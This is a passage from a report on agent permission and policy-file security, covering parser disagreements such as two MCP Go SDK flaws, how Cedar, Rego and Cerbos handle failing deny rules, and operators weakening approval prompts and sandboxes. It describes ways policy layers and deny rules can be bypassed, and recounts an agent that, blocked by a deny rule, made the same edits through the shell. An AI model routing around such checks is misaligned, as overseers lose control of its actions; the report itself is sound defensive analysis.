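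Fratric still considers DER much safer than XML against flaws of this kind, and once challenged a conference audience to find two XML parsers that always give the same output.

### Two flaws in the MCP Go SDK

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of messages between AI applications and external tools. These messages follow an older standard, JSON-RPC 2.0, which specifies the exact name of each field. In 2026, Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported two flaws in how the Go SDK, a toolkit for building MCP software in the Go programming language, read those names.

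The first is CVE-2026-27896, which the National Vulnerability Database published on 25 February. The SDK parsed messages with Go's standard JSON library, which treats `Deny` and `deny` as the same field. According to the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), the library also treats two unusual characters as the plain letters "s" and "k." The SDK therefore accepted messages that the standard doesn't allow.

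According to the advisory, "proxies or policy layers" looking for exact field names "may have failed to detect or filter these messages." It also lists inconsistency between toolkits as a possible consequence, because the TypeScript and Python versions match names exactly and would reject messages the Go version accepted.

Version 1.3.1 of the SDK replaced the standard library with a case-sensitive parser from another project, segmentio/encoding. Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, a copy of the second advisory, explains that the new parser treated a field name followed by null characters as identical to the plain name. If a message contained both, the later one took effect and could override the intended message. The sentence about policy layers also appears word for word in this advisory.

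| | First advisory | Second advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Parser at fault | Go's standard JSON library | Its replacement, segmentio/encoding |
| What it tolerated | Different capitals and two look-alike characters | Null characters after a field name |
| Severity score | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Repair | A different parser, in SDK version 1.3.1 | A patched version of the new parser, in SDK version 1.4.1 |

Anyone who installed the first fix promptly therefore got the second flaw, which has the higher score. The maintainers had chosen a replacement parser that was strict about capitals, but such a parser can still be lenient about other things. Comparing it with the TypeScript and Python toolkits on many different irregular names might have caught the difference, although no such test covers every case.

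In scoring the first flaw, GitHub recorded no direct harm to the program that contains the SDK. All the potential harm is to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems connected to that program. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* classes the flaw partly as an interpretation conflict, and the second advisory uses the same category. The SDK acted on the message as its parser read it, and the danger came from some other program having read the message differently.

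Suppose a company places a proxy between its agents and a tool server, and the proxy's policy file forbids one dangerous tool. The file is valid and the proxy has read it correctly. A message then arrives with irregular field names, and the proxy doesn't recognise it as a request to use a tool. If the proxy forwards messages it can't classify, a server built on the old SDK may run the forbidden tool, but if it refuses them, the message never reaches the server.

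The company could have followed every recommendation for strict parsing of policy files and still been exposed, because the parsers disagreed about the request. The remedy is to parse messages just as strictly. For the second flaw, a proxy would also have had to reject messages with unfamiliar field names, since a message could contain an ordinary name alongside the irregular one.

Testing with only one toolkit could also mislead the company. If it sent irregular messages to a server built with the Python toolkit, the server would reject them, and the company might conclude that the proxy didn't need to reject them too.

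A model that follows planted instructions couldn't normally exploit either flaw by itself, because the model chooses a tool and the values to pass to it, while ordinary client software writes the field names. The advisory for the first flaw refers to a malicious "peer," meaning the program at the other end of the connection. An agent that can run its own code might be able to send messages that exploit these flaws directly, but it could also cause harm in simpler ways.

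### Leniency, unclear specifications and bugs

The table gives each flaw's main cause and a judgement on whether strict parsing would have prevented it. Strict parsing here means rejecting whatever the existing specification forbids.

| Flaw | Main cause | Would strict parsing have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| X.509: null character in a name | Leniency | Yes, in the browser's library or in every authority |
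| X.509: several names in one certificate | Unclear specification | Only with an added rule against repeated names |
| X.509: miscalculated field codes | Ordinary bug | Not reliably |
| Android: two files with one name | Unclear specification | Only with an added rule, which the fix introduced |
| CouchDB: two lists of roles | Unclear specification | Only if a parser also rejected duplicate keys |
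| Apple, 2020: malformed XML | Leniency | Yes |
| Apple, 2022: ignored lengths | Ordinary bug, combined with leniency about lengths | Yes, and the fix was a stricter check |
| MCP, first flaw | Leniency | Yes |
| MCP, second flaw | Leniency in the replacement parser | Yes |

Some of these labels are debatable. Ali and Smith classify Apple's 2020 flaw as a programming bug because one parser miscounted the characters in a comment. The table lists it as leniency because they also attribute the attacks to parsers that accepted more than the specification allows, and rejecting malformed comments would have made the miscount harmless.

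By this count, strict parsing alone would have prevented five of the nine flaws. The three that involved repeated names or keys fit the case for strict parsing less well, and they include both flaws that attackers are known to have used. Android's and CouchDB's parsers accepted input that their formats permitted. Under each format, programmers could choose which copy counted, and they chose differently.

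In most of these cases, the enforcing program granted something based on an irregular or ambiguous input. The third position, which treats an unreadable or ambiguous permission as no permission, would have worked about as well as rejecting the whole input, provided that the program noticed the problem. A browser that treated a doubtful name as matching no site would have been safe, and so would a database that granted neither list of roles.

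However, these cases don't test the third position's weak point. Each input was a request for access or a claim of identity, so ignoring the doubtful part was always the safe choice. None contained a prohibition that a parser could lose, as a policy file with a deny list does.

### From these cases to agent policy files

The older cases are good evidence that disagreement between parsers can defeat a security check. The MCP advisories are weaker evidence because they use conditional language throughout, name no proxy or policy product that the flaws defeated, and report no attacks. They matter mainly because they concern recent software in the agent ecosystem and explicitly mention policy layers.

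The advisories and accounts cited here are about other software, so they don't show whether anyone has attacked an agent through its policy file. The case for a real risk to policy files rests on analogy with that software, and its strength depends on who wrote the file.

In all five cases, an attacker could write the input, and one program acted because another had approved it. Both conditions can also hold for an agent's settings file in a downloaded repository, if a developer reviews the file by eye or with a scanner and then marks the folder as trusted. The review serves the same purpose as the comparison with the profile in Apple's case. Apple's case is therefore a reasonable warning about shared project files, but a poor guide to the files that administrators deploy.

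Requests also pass through more than one parser. In 2026 researchers reported that some agents' command filters interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it. This is closer to the MCP flaws than to Apple's, because the policy is correct but fails when a program misinterprets the action.

There is already one documented mismatch over real agent policy files. Kapner and colleagues' scanner and its audit both misinterpreted a valid rule in the same way, so rejecting malformed input would not have corrected the error.

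## Do different policy engines decide the same rule alike?

Two engines can build the same syntax tree from a rule and still reach opposite decisions. A grammar defines which rules are valid, but not what an engine should do when a rule tests a missing value or which folder a path starts from, and engines differ on both. Even the strictest parser reports no error in these cases, because the file contains none.

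### A deny rule that tests a missing field

Suppose an operator lets an agent publish web pages, but only once a person has reviewed them. Here is that policy in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, which writes allow rules as `permit` and deny rules as `forbid`:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource)
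unless { context.reviewed == true };
```

Each time the agent tries to publish a page, the application around it sends the engine a request, along with extra facts that Cedar calls the context. If someone has reviewed the page, the application adds `reviewed: true` to the context. Otherwise it adds nothing, which is common in such software.

When the agent tries to publish an unreviewed page, the permit rule matches, but the forbid rule raises an error because the `reviewed` field it checks is missing. Two engines that both parsed the rules correctly can then decide differently. An engine that skips failing rules drops the forbid rule and allows the page to be published, because the permit rule still matches. An engine that denies on error refuses the request.

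The forbid rule fails in exactly the situation where the operator wanted a refusal. Testing may not reveal this, because both engines give the correct answers when `reviewed` is set, whether to true or to false.

Denying on error isn't always right either. Suppose the forbid rule said `when { context.embargoed == true }` and the application added `embargoed` only to embargoed pages. Ordinary pages would lack the field, so an engine that denies on error would block them all, while one that skips the rule would do what the operator intended.

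An engine could instead treat a missing field as false, which gives the right answer for both of these rules. But if a rule forbids publishing `unless { context.contains_secrets == false }` and the scanner that supplies the value never ran, the engine would treat the page as free of secrets. The meaning of a missing field depends on the application, and the engine can't determine it from the text of the rule.

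### Cedar's three combining rules

Several agent products check tool calls against Cedar rules. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, for example, describes a component of an agent toolkit that turns each tool call into a Cedar request. The engine evaluates the relevant rules one at a time and then combines the results. The security guide in Cedar's documentation gives three principles for doing so:

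- **Default deny:** Cedar refuses a request unless some permit rule evaluates to true.
- **Forbid overrides permit:** one forbid rule that evaluates to true is enough to refuse the request, however many permit rules match.
- **Skip-on-error:** a rule that raises an error plays no part in the decision.

Skipping a permit rule is safe when the rule causes an error. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which covers Amazon's gateway for agent tools, includes a rule that lets one named user process refunds below $500. If a request arrived without an amount, Cedar would hit an error evaluating the rule and skip it. No other rule would grant the refund, so the agent couldn't make it.

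Skipping a forbid rule removes a protection, and Cedar's developers know this. The tests in Cedar's source code include a forbid rule that checks a missing field, alongside a permit rule that covers everything, and the expected result is Allow. The second principle still holds here. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof of that principle for a formal model of Cedar, but the proof covers only forbid rules that evaluate to true, and a rule that fails never does.

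The designers could have avoided some of these errors by giving missing fields a value. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that they considered a null value, which programmers call the "billion dollar mistake," but rejected it because it was unclear what a lookup on a missing item should return. The language is lenient elsewhere. For example, a rule can compare two items for equality even if the application has supplied no data about them.

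A comment in Cedar's source code records that the developers debated other responses to errors, and they left room to add one later. Skipping a faulty rule is probably attractive mainly because it keeps rules independent. If one team writes a faulty rule, the engine can still grant requests that other teams' rules permit, whereas an engine that refused on any error could lock everyone out. Cedar's other guarantees don't seem to require skipping. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that the order of the rules never changes a decision and that the engine can safely evaluate only the rules relevant to a request. An engine that refused a request whenever a relevant rule failed could have both properties.

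Cedar returns a list of the rules that failed along with its decision. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about common mistakes, describes a forbid rule much like the one on reviews, in which a missing key allows a connection to an administrators' endpoint. It suggests that an application could override an Allow if the list of errors isn't empty. That turns skip-on-error into deny-on-error, so such an application would also block pages that lack an `embargoed` field.

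The same post shows that skipping a permit rule can also cause harm. In its example, a rule allows logins from a company's main site, or from an emergency account on any site, but the field that identifies the emergency account is misspelled. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as its first half is true, so logins at the main site work without an error. The rule fails only when the main site is unavailable and someone needs the emergency account.

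### Catching the error before the rule is used

Cedar's answer to these problems is a validator, a separate program that compares rules with a schema before an operator puts them to use. If the schema lists `reviewed` as optional, the validator rejects any rule that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The operator then has to write the condition with a guard:

```cedar
unless { context has reviewed && context.reviewed == true };
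```

If the field is missing, the first half of the condition is false, no error occurs, and the forbid rule applies. An engine that skips failing rules and an engine that denies on error now both refuse the request. The guard defines how to handle a missing field, which the original rule left open.

The validator also catches mistakes that raise no error when the engine runs. One example in Cedar's documentation on validation misspells the type `User` as `Uzer`. The rule is well formed and evaluates without error, but it never matches. A forbid rule with this mistake would block nothing, even in an engine that denies on error.

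Amazon has proved that a validated rule won't raise most kinds of error, provided that each request also fits the schema. The exceptions include arithmetic whose result is too large for Cedar to store, and references to items that the application hasn't supplied. If a validated rule compares a job level with a number and the application sends the word "admin" as the level, the rule fails. By default, the application is responsible for checking requests, and operators don't have to run the validator. A later change to the schema can also make a valid rule fail.

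### Products that change Cedar's combining rules

Products that adopt the Cedar language may not reach the same decisions as Cedar, because they can combine the results in their own way. At least one product departs from each of the three principles.

Redpanda, a data company, uses Cedar to control who may use or change AI agents and their tools on its platform, a feature still in preview. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026), the platform refuses a request if a forbid rule hits an error during evaluation. Moving the publishing policy unchanged from standard Cedar to an engine with this error rule would reverse the decision for every unreviewed page.

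Redpanda's documentation also shows how denying on error can block too much. Its example rule forbids people outside a certain group from reading agents that carry an export-control tag. Without a guard for missing tags, the rule would fail for every agent that has no such tag, and the platform would block access to all of them. Redpanda therefore rejects the unguarded rule when someone tries to save it. This check catches most faulty rules while a person is there to fix them, and denying on error covers those that get through.

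Some rules escape both. Redpanda's data omits any true-or-false field that is false, so the platform can't distinguish "false" from "absent." A forbid rule that checks that `enabled` exists and then tests whether it is false is valid and properly guarded, and it saves without an error, but it never matches.

Redpanda does check permit rules more strictly than forbid rules when people save them. It groups actions, such as all those that read something, and these groups grow when new resource types appear. A permit rule that names a group must therefore specify the resource type, because otherwise a later release could widen the permission. Forbid rules are exempt because a wider prohibition can only restrict more.

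Spice AI's runtime also reads Cedar rules, but it makes the first principle, default deny, configurable. Its `default` option determines whether to allow or deny a request that no rule matches, and the sample configuration sets it to allow. The second principle is also configurable in the permission service that NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes. That service supports Cedar conditions, but a forbid rule takes precedence only "under the configured evaluation priority." An operator reading a Cedar rule for either product needs to know the product's settings as well as the language.

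### Undefined values in Rego

Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has its own language, Rego. Reading a missing field in Rego returns "undefined" instead of raising an error. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that any expression that refers to an undefined value is normally undefined too. This includes comparisons that use `!=` ("not equal"). If a field is missing, the test of whether it differs from true is therefore undefined, and a rule that depends on that test produces no result.

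The publishing rule could take either of these forms in Rego:

```rego
deny if input.reviewed != true
deny if not input.reviewed
```

The two lines mean much the same in English, and they give the same results when `reviewed` is true or false. When the field is missing, only the second line produces a denial, because Rego's `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined. A reviewer who doesn't know this would probably consider the lines interchangeable.

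Open Policy Agent's documentation shows how an error message can disable a deny rule. In its example, two deny rules check whether a person's role and location are on approved lists, and each builds an error message that includes the person's username. The request has an unapproved role and location but no username, which neither check uses. One rule still refuses the request because it builds its message with a newer feature that inserts a placeholder for missing values. The other uses an older text function that needs every value, so the rule becomes undefined and gives no result. Open Policy Agent recommends the newer feature for this reason.

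Rego also leaves more to the application than Cedar does. If no rule produces a value and the author hasn't written a default, a query can return no result, and the application has to decide how to treat that. An application that checks only for a denial would let the action proceed.

### Cerbos's strict evaluation mode

Cerbos, another policy engine, recently began offering both responses to a failing rule. Olivier (2026) explains in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* that when a condition raised an error, typically because of an unknown field or a value of the wrong type, Cerbos previously logged the error and treated the condition as unsatisfied. Olivier considers this safe for an allow rule, which then grants nothing, but with a deny rule, evaluation continues as if the rule weren't there.

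Cerbos's 13 August 2026 release added a strict evaluation mode, in which an error in a condition makes Cerbos deny the affected action. The denial is deliberately narrow, so if a shared variable fails, Cerbos denies only the actions whose conditions use it and evaluates the rest of the policy as usual. The main objection to denying on error is that one faulty rule can disrupt everyone else's work, and this limits the disruption. The mode doesn't appear to distinguish between allow and deny rules, though, so an error in one allow rule may block an action that another allow rule grants.

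Strict evaluation is off by default, even after an upgrade. Olivier advises operators to run their tests in the new mode first, to find the conditions that would start to deny requests. The default protects existing customers from unexpected denials, but new customers who keep it get the behaviour that Olivier regards as unsafe for deny rules.

The table shows how each engine would decide the publishing request, based on its documented behaviour. It assumes that each engine accepts the rule without a guard and that the application using Rego publishes the page unless it receives a denial.

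| Engine | `reviewed` is true | `reviewed` is false | `reviewed` is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| Cedar with Redpanda's error rule | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Rego, using `!=` | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| Rego, using `not` | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cerbos, default settings | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| Cerbos, strict evaluation | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |

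Decisions can also change between releases of one engine. The August release of Cerbos updates the library that evaluates conditions, and the new version is stricter about unknown fields, so some of the database search filters that Cerbos derives from a policy differ from those in earlier releases. The release also fixed four functions that compare lists. Their results had depended on the lengths of the lists when one list held whole numbers and the other held decimals.

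### A benchmark of four engines

Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes an attempt to test such differences systematically. Doyensec, the security firm whose researcher reported the MCP flaws, built the test framework, and Teleport, which makes access-control software, funded it. The results cover Teleport's own engine as well as Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, which decides requests by following recorded relationships between users and resources.

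The project builds on a 2024 comparison of policy languages that Amazon commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. That comparison analysed threats on paper, and Doyensec wanted tests that run. Each of the 27 test cases specifies an expected result and, for each engine, a policy and a request. The framework runs every engine in its own container and compares the actual result with the expected one. Four of the tests bear on failing rules and missing values:

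| Test | Rego | Cedar | OpenFGA | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules still apply when errors occur | Fail | Fail (predicted) | Pass | Pass |
| Undefined values in rules don't affect decisions | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not applicable |
| Negating an undefined value | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Validation catches overflow and missing items | Pass | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |

Doyensec predicted 32 of the 90 results that apply to an engine instead of measuring them. Cedar's failure in the first row is one of these, but it is a safe prediction because Cedar's own tests check for the same behaviour. Doyensec measured Cedar's failure in the last row, and it matches the exceptions that Cedar's documentation lists for the validator.

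Cedar's pass in the second row is harder to reconcile with the first row, because reading a missing field is a common cause of errors in Cedar rules. The published results give only a title for each test, and the difference may come from how Doyensec wrote the policies. Rego's failures may have the same explanation, since a Rego policy can pass or fail such a test depending on how its author wrote it, as the two versions of the publishing rule show.

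Teleport warns against using the results to rank engines. The framework is meant to track one engine across versions, and Doyensec didn't tune the engines, so comparisons between them could mislead. The write-up still sums up the engines side by side and calls Rego expressive but error-prone. Because a vendor paid for tests that include its own product, the results are more useful as a list of behaviours for operators to check in their own engine than as a ranking.

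### Conditions that an engine cannot check

An engine may also be unable to evaluate part of a rule. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a language model to convert 714 policy sentences into formal rules. The sentences came from public requirements documents for systems such as health records and course registration. The researchers then loaded the rules into the Policy Machine, a reference engine from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

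The Policy Machine accepted every statement and gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But its language cannot express conditions. If a document lets students register only until registration closes, the Policy Machine receives a rule that lets them register, with the time limit in a comment that it ignores. Of the 715 permissions, 98 (13.7%) became broader than the documents stated.

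The 390 requests couldn't reveal this, because Habib and colleagues derived the expected answers from the converted rules. They state that the test shows only that the engine enforces those rules as written. An operator who tests an agent's policy the same way, by comparing decisions with the file, would miss anything the file had already lost.

Habib and colleagues then tried a second, strict export. It omits every conditional permission, and the application gets a list of these to check itself. Conditional prohibitions stay in and always apply. With this export, the Policy Machine refused 23 of the 390 requests it had previously granted and granted none it had previously refused. They recommend this version for real use.

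This takes the position that errors may only tighten a policy and extends it to rules that an engine reads correctly but can't fully apply. It has a similar drawback. The 98 permissions don't work until somebody adds the checks to the application, and a ban on editing a paper after the deadline becomes a ban on editing it at all.

The 13.7% figure doesn't carry over to agent policies, since requirements documents describe people's access to business systems and may contain more or fewer conditions than agent policies do. The same mechanism could easily affect agent policies, for example if an operator moved a rule that allows deployments only during working hours to an engine that has no access to the current time.

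### Which folder a path names

Coding agents' permission rules are mostly patterns for commands and file paths, so missing fields matter less. But what a path pattern matches depends on the directory it starts from, and an operator may assume a different directory from the one the engine uses.

*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes an incident from November. Bell Main keeps a training project in two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, and each has a folder called `content`. To protect the folder in the code repository, Bell Main put the rule `Edit(./content/**)` in that repository's settings file. In Claude Code, a path that begins with `./` starts from the current directory, wherever the settings file is. The session began in the code repository and then moved to the other one, where the rule blocked the folder that the agent was supposed to edit and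 stopped protecting the one in the code repository.

A rule against reading the code repository's `.env` file had the same form and stopped working in the same way. The sample policy in Anthropic's documentation, `Read(./.env)`, also has that form. It works as most readers expect as long as the session stays in one project.

A strict parser would have found nothing wrong with this file, and an engine that resolved `./` from the location of the settings file would have done what Bell Main meant. Both conventions are reasonable. Even a scanner that applies the right convention can't determine from the file alone which folder the rule protects, because that depends on where the session goes.

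The mismatch came to light because the rule blocked the agent's changes. The agent then made them through the shell, which the rule didn't fully cover, and reported that it had done so. Bell Main at first mistook the refusal for a content-safety check, and the agent eventually traced the rule to the wrong repository. If the second repository hadn't contained a folder called `content`, the rule would have blocked nothing and the missing protection could have gone unnoticed.

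The obvious repair is to remove the dot, because a path with one leading slash starts from the session's main working directory. Bell Main held off because the trouble had begun with a session that started in one place and worked in another. The plan is to try editing the protected folder from the top of the repository, from a subfolder and from the other repository, and confirm that each edit is refused. Testing these decisions is the only way to find an error in a file that every parser accepts.

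### Tool lists and plain-language rules

The Agent Skills specification, which defines instruction packages that several agents can load, includes an optional field, `allowed-tools`, listing tools that a skill may use without further approval. The specification marks the field as experimental, with support that may vary between agents. Two agents can therefore parse the same skill header identically, yet one may act on the list while the other ignores it.

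If the field only saves the user from approval prompts, ignoring it is harmless because the agent just asks more often. But the name can also be read to mean that the skill may use only the listed tools. A skill author who relies on that reading to block shell commands may get no protection, even from an agent that supports the field. A ban belongs in the agent's own deny rules, which the engine enforces whatever the skill contains.

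Rules in plain English have no defined meaning for an engine to implement, so the result depends on the reader. For example, AWS's refund example requires refunds to be "$500 or less," but its Cedar rule permits only amounts below 500, so it doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500.

Habib and colleagues measured how far two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, differ on the same plain-language rules. They gave both models the 714 sentences with the same template to fill in. They then marked whether the formal rules were faithful to each sentence, without knowing which system had produced them. Qwen's output was faithful for 95.7% of sentences and gpt-oss's for 91.7%. That is about 31 and 59 errors, so one model was right and the other wrong on between 4% and 13% of the sentences, depending on how far their errors overlapped.

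When the models wrote the rules directly, without the template, the shares fell to 89.5% and 80.1%, and the gap between the models more than doubled. In an earlier study of the same documents, two human annotators also didn't always agree on whether a sentence stated a permission, a prohibition or something else.

This experiment tested whether models translate rules correctly, not whether an agent obeys them. A model could understand a rule and still break it during a long task. The figures matter most for operators who write policies in English and have a model convert them into a policy file. A strict schema won't catch most of the errors in that step. Habib and colleagues used 120 correct rules that had been deliberately altered to cover too much, such as a whole patient record instead of one identifier. Checks on the structure of the policy found 11 of them. In their own method, a second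 model call compares each finished rule with its source sentence. On the Qwen output, this method sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

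## Does strictness push operators to switch protections off?

Cerbos leaves strict evaluation off by default, which reflects a common objection to strict controls. The objection is that people work around a control that gets in their way too often, and may end up less protected than they would be with a looser one.

Agent makers have published many figures that seem to support the objection, but most concern approval prompts, which work differently from a parser that rejects a policy file. Three kinds of strictness should be considered separately because they interrupt people at different times and leave them different ways to get around the interruption.

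| Kind | When it gets in the way | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a file | At startup or on reload, after an edit or an upgrade | Delete the file, cut lines until it loads, or run a repair command |
| Refusing an action | Each time the agent tries something forbidden | Remove the rule or turn off the sandbox |
| Asking for approval | Often many times in one session | Approve without reading, add a broad allow rule, or turn prompts off |

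### Web policies, SELinux and Kubernetes

Older security systems mostly refuse actions. Content Security Policy (CSP) is the closest of them to an agent's allow list. A website uses it to tell browsers which scripts may run on its pages, so that they block any script an attacker has planted. A browser that finds an unknown directive in a CSP skips it and applies the rest, so it parses the policy leniently even though the policy's limits on scripts are strict.

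In 2016 Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google published *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, based on a search-engine index of about 100 billion pages. They found CSP on 1,680,867 hosts, which used 26,011 different policies. Of the policies that tried to limit scripts, 94.68% failed to do so, and 99.34% of the hosts with a CSP got no protection from it against injected scripts.

Some of this fits the objection. Many older sites have scripts written directly into their pages, which CSP blocks unless the policy contains the keyword `unsafe-inline`. A developer who adds the keyword to get the site working again gives up most of the protection. Other developers weakened their policies without realizing it. Of the 15 domains that policies most often trusted as sources of scripts, 14 hosted something that let an attacker bypass the policy, and a developer who listed one of them had no easy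 way to know. The 94.68% therefore includes policies that developers thought were strict as well as ones they loosened on purpose.

Sebastian Roth and colleagues followed this up in 2020 with *Complex Security Policy?*. They used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains from 2012 to 2018, then contacted and surveyed site operators. Operators had often tried to restrict scripts, found it too complicated and given up on CSP altogether, so they also lost the protections that were easy to set up. For example, CSP can stop other sites from embedding a page with one short line, but many operators didn't know this.

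Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) restricts each program on a machine to certain files and services. In enforcing mode it blocks forbidden actions, and in permissive mode, which exists for testing, it only logs them. For years, the official guide to installing Kubernetes on Red Hat's systems included a step to switch SELinux to permissive mode, a change described there as effectively disabling it. The step was included because the policy blocked containers from files they needed. Major Hayden, a Linux engineer, created the website Stop Disabling SELinux to argue against the practice. These examples show that some operators switch the protection off, but give little idea of how many machines run that way.

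Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across a cluster of machines, had the same problem with PodSecurityPolicy, a feature that refused containers that asked for dangerous privileges. The project announced in 2021 that it would drop the feature, and removed it in 2022. The maintainers explained that the way policies applied to containers confused nearly everyone and that people easily granted more than they intended. They also said nobody could try out a policy before enforcing it, which made it impractical to add one safely to a cluster already in use. The replacement can refuse a violation, warn the user about it, or just record it. An administrator can also enforce a loose standard while warning about violations of a stricter one.

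Another Kubernetes feature, the admission webhook, asks an outside program to approve changes to the cluster. Administrators can choose to refuse changes (`Fail`) or let them through (`Ignore`) when that program doesn't respond. The default was `Ignore` in the beta version and became `Fail` in the stable one. The outside program often runs on the same cluster, so if it goes down under `Fail`, the cluster may refuse the change that would restart it. Kubernetes therefore advises administrators to exempt the program's own part of the cluster from the check.

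People seem to have given up on CSP and PodSecurityPolicy at least as much because they couldn't understand or test the policies as because the policies blocked things, though neither case cleanly separates the two causes.

### How often people approve prompts

The figures on agents come mostly from the companies that make them, usually in articles promoting a replacement for prompts. Anthropic reported in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The second article announced that a classifier would take over most approvals, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that people make poor approval decisions.

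A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI feature in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. The second agent doesn't get tired, yet it approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal traffic.

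Anthropic has two better pieces of evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts, so they do push back when the question seems worth answering. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

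The 13.6% is probably too low for ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) fit the experiment's results. One participant clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Interviewees were more willing to approve actions that matched what they had asked for, which suggests they were still using some judgment.

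In Anthropic's telemetry, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble, and warns that this approach relies on someone noticing when the agent drifts.

A second model given the job of approving actions can approve too much. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three widely used coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, whereas an out-of-scope action may look harmless to a checker that has only a vague request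 to compare it with. As the paper's title indicates, the remedy is to tell the checker explicitly what the user has authorised, and a policy file is one place to write that down.

### Broad rules and modes without prompts

Many people reduce the prompts by editing their policy. Anthropic reported that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is effectively the same because a Python script can do almost anything a shell can. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with such a rule. Even if they are shares of the smaller group, about 24% of active users have effectively unlimited shell access.

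Anthropic also reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is a poor measure of how many people switch protections off, because it includes users who stopped the prompts for only one test command.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, looked at the same behaviour from outside. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had put on GitHub and counted the permissions in them:

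- 29.0% allowed the file-search command `find` with any arguments, although it can also run other programs.
- 22.2% allowed the delete command `rm`.
- 14.5% allowed any Python script.
- 1.1% contained a deny rule of any kind.

UpGuard sells security products and describes the results in alarming terms. Developers don't normally put these personal files in a shared repository, so the ones who did may be less careful than most. Still, the counts come directly from the files, and anyone could repeat them. The counts also show that Claude Code encourages broad rules. When someone keeps approving similar commands, it offers to add a rule that covers them all, and that rule often accepts any arguments.

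Only about 200 of UpGuard's files (1.1%) had a deny rule that lenient parsing could lose. In most of the others, the more likely faults are a permission that was written too broadly and an allow rule that fails to load, which brings back a permission prompt. Policies that administrators write may look very different.

OpenAI saw the same habits among Codex users. According to Trębacz and colleagues, restrictions led them to switch to Full Access mode, write overly permissive rules, and approve commands they didn't fully understand. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without any restrictions.

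*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an independent study by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. The reports are nearly all complaints, so they don't show how often unprompted agents cause harm. An agent did most of the labelling, starting from 100 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand, and the researchers reviewed its output.

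### What sandboxes change

Wang and colleagues distinguish products that prompt before each action from those that prompt only when an action would cross a sandbox's boundary. The second design prompts far less often. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts after adding a sandbox to Claude Code. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). That source is weak, and the figure comes from Cursor itself.

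OpenAI gives the most detailed illustration. Of 10,000 actions in a typical slice of its internal use, 9,280 needed no approval because they stayed inside the sandbox, whose boundary was a fixed rule that didn't depend on anyone's attention. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so 3 interruptions remained.

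Each of these companies was promoting its own sandbox. Their figures also count only questions, and a sandbox replaces some questions with refusals. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox fitted the work badly, for example by blocking a test suite, a project build or the graphics processor. The product then offered to run the command again outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed people to turn the sandbox off. Of the six products they compared, three left the sandbox off by default, two turned it on by default but could fall back to running without it, and one had no sandbox.

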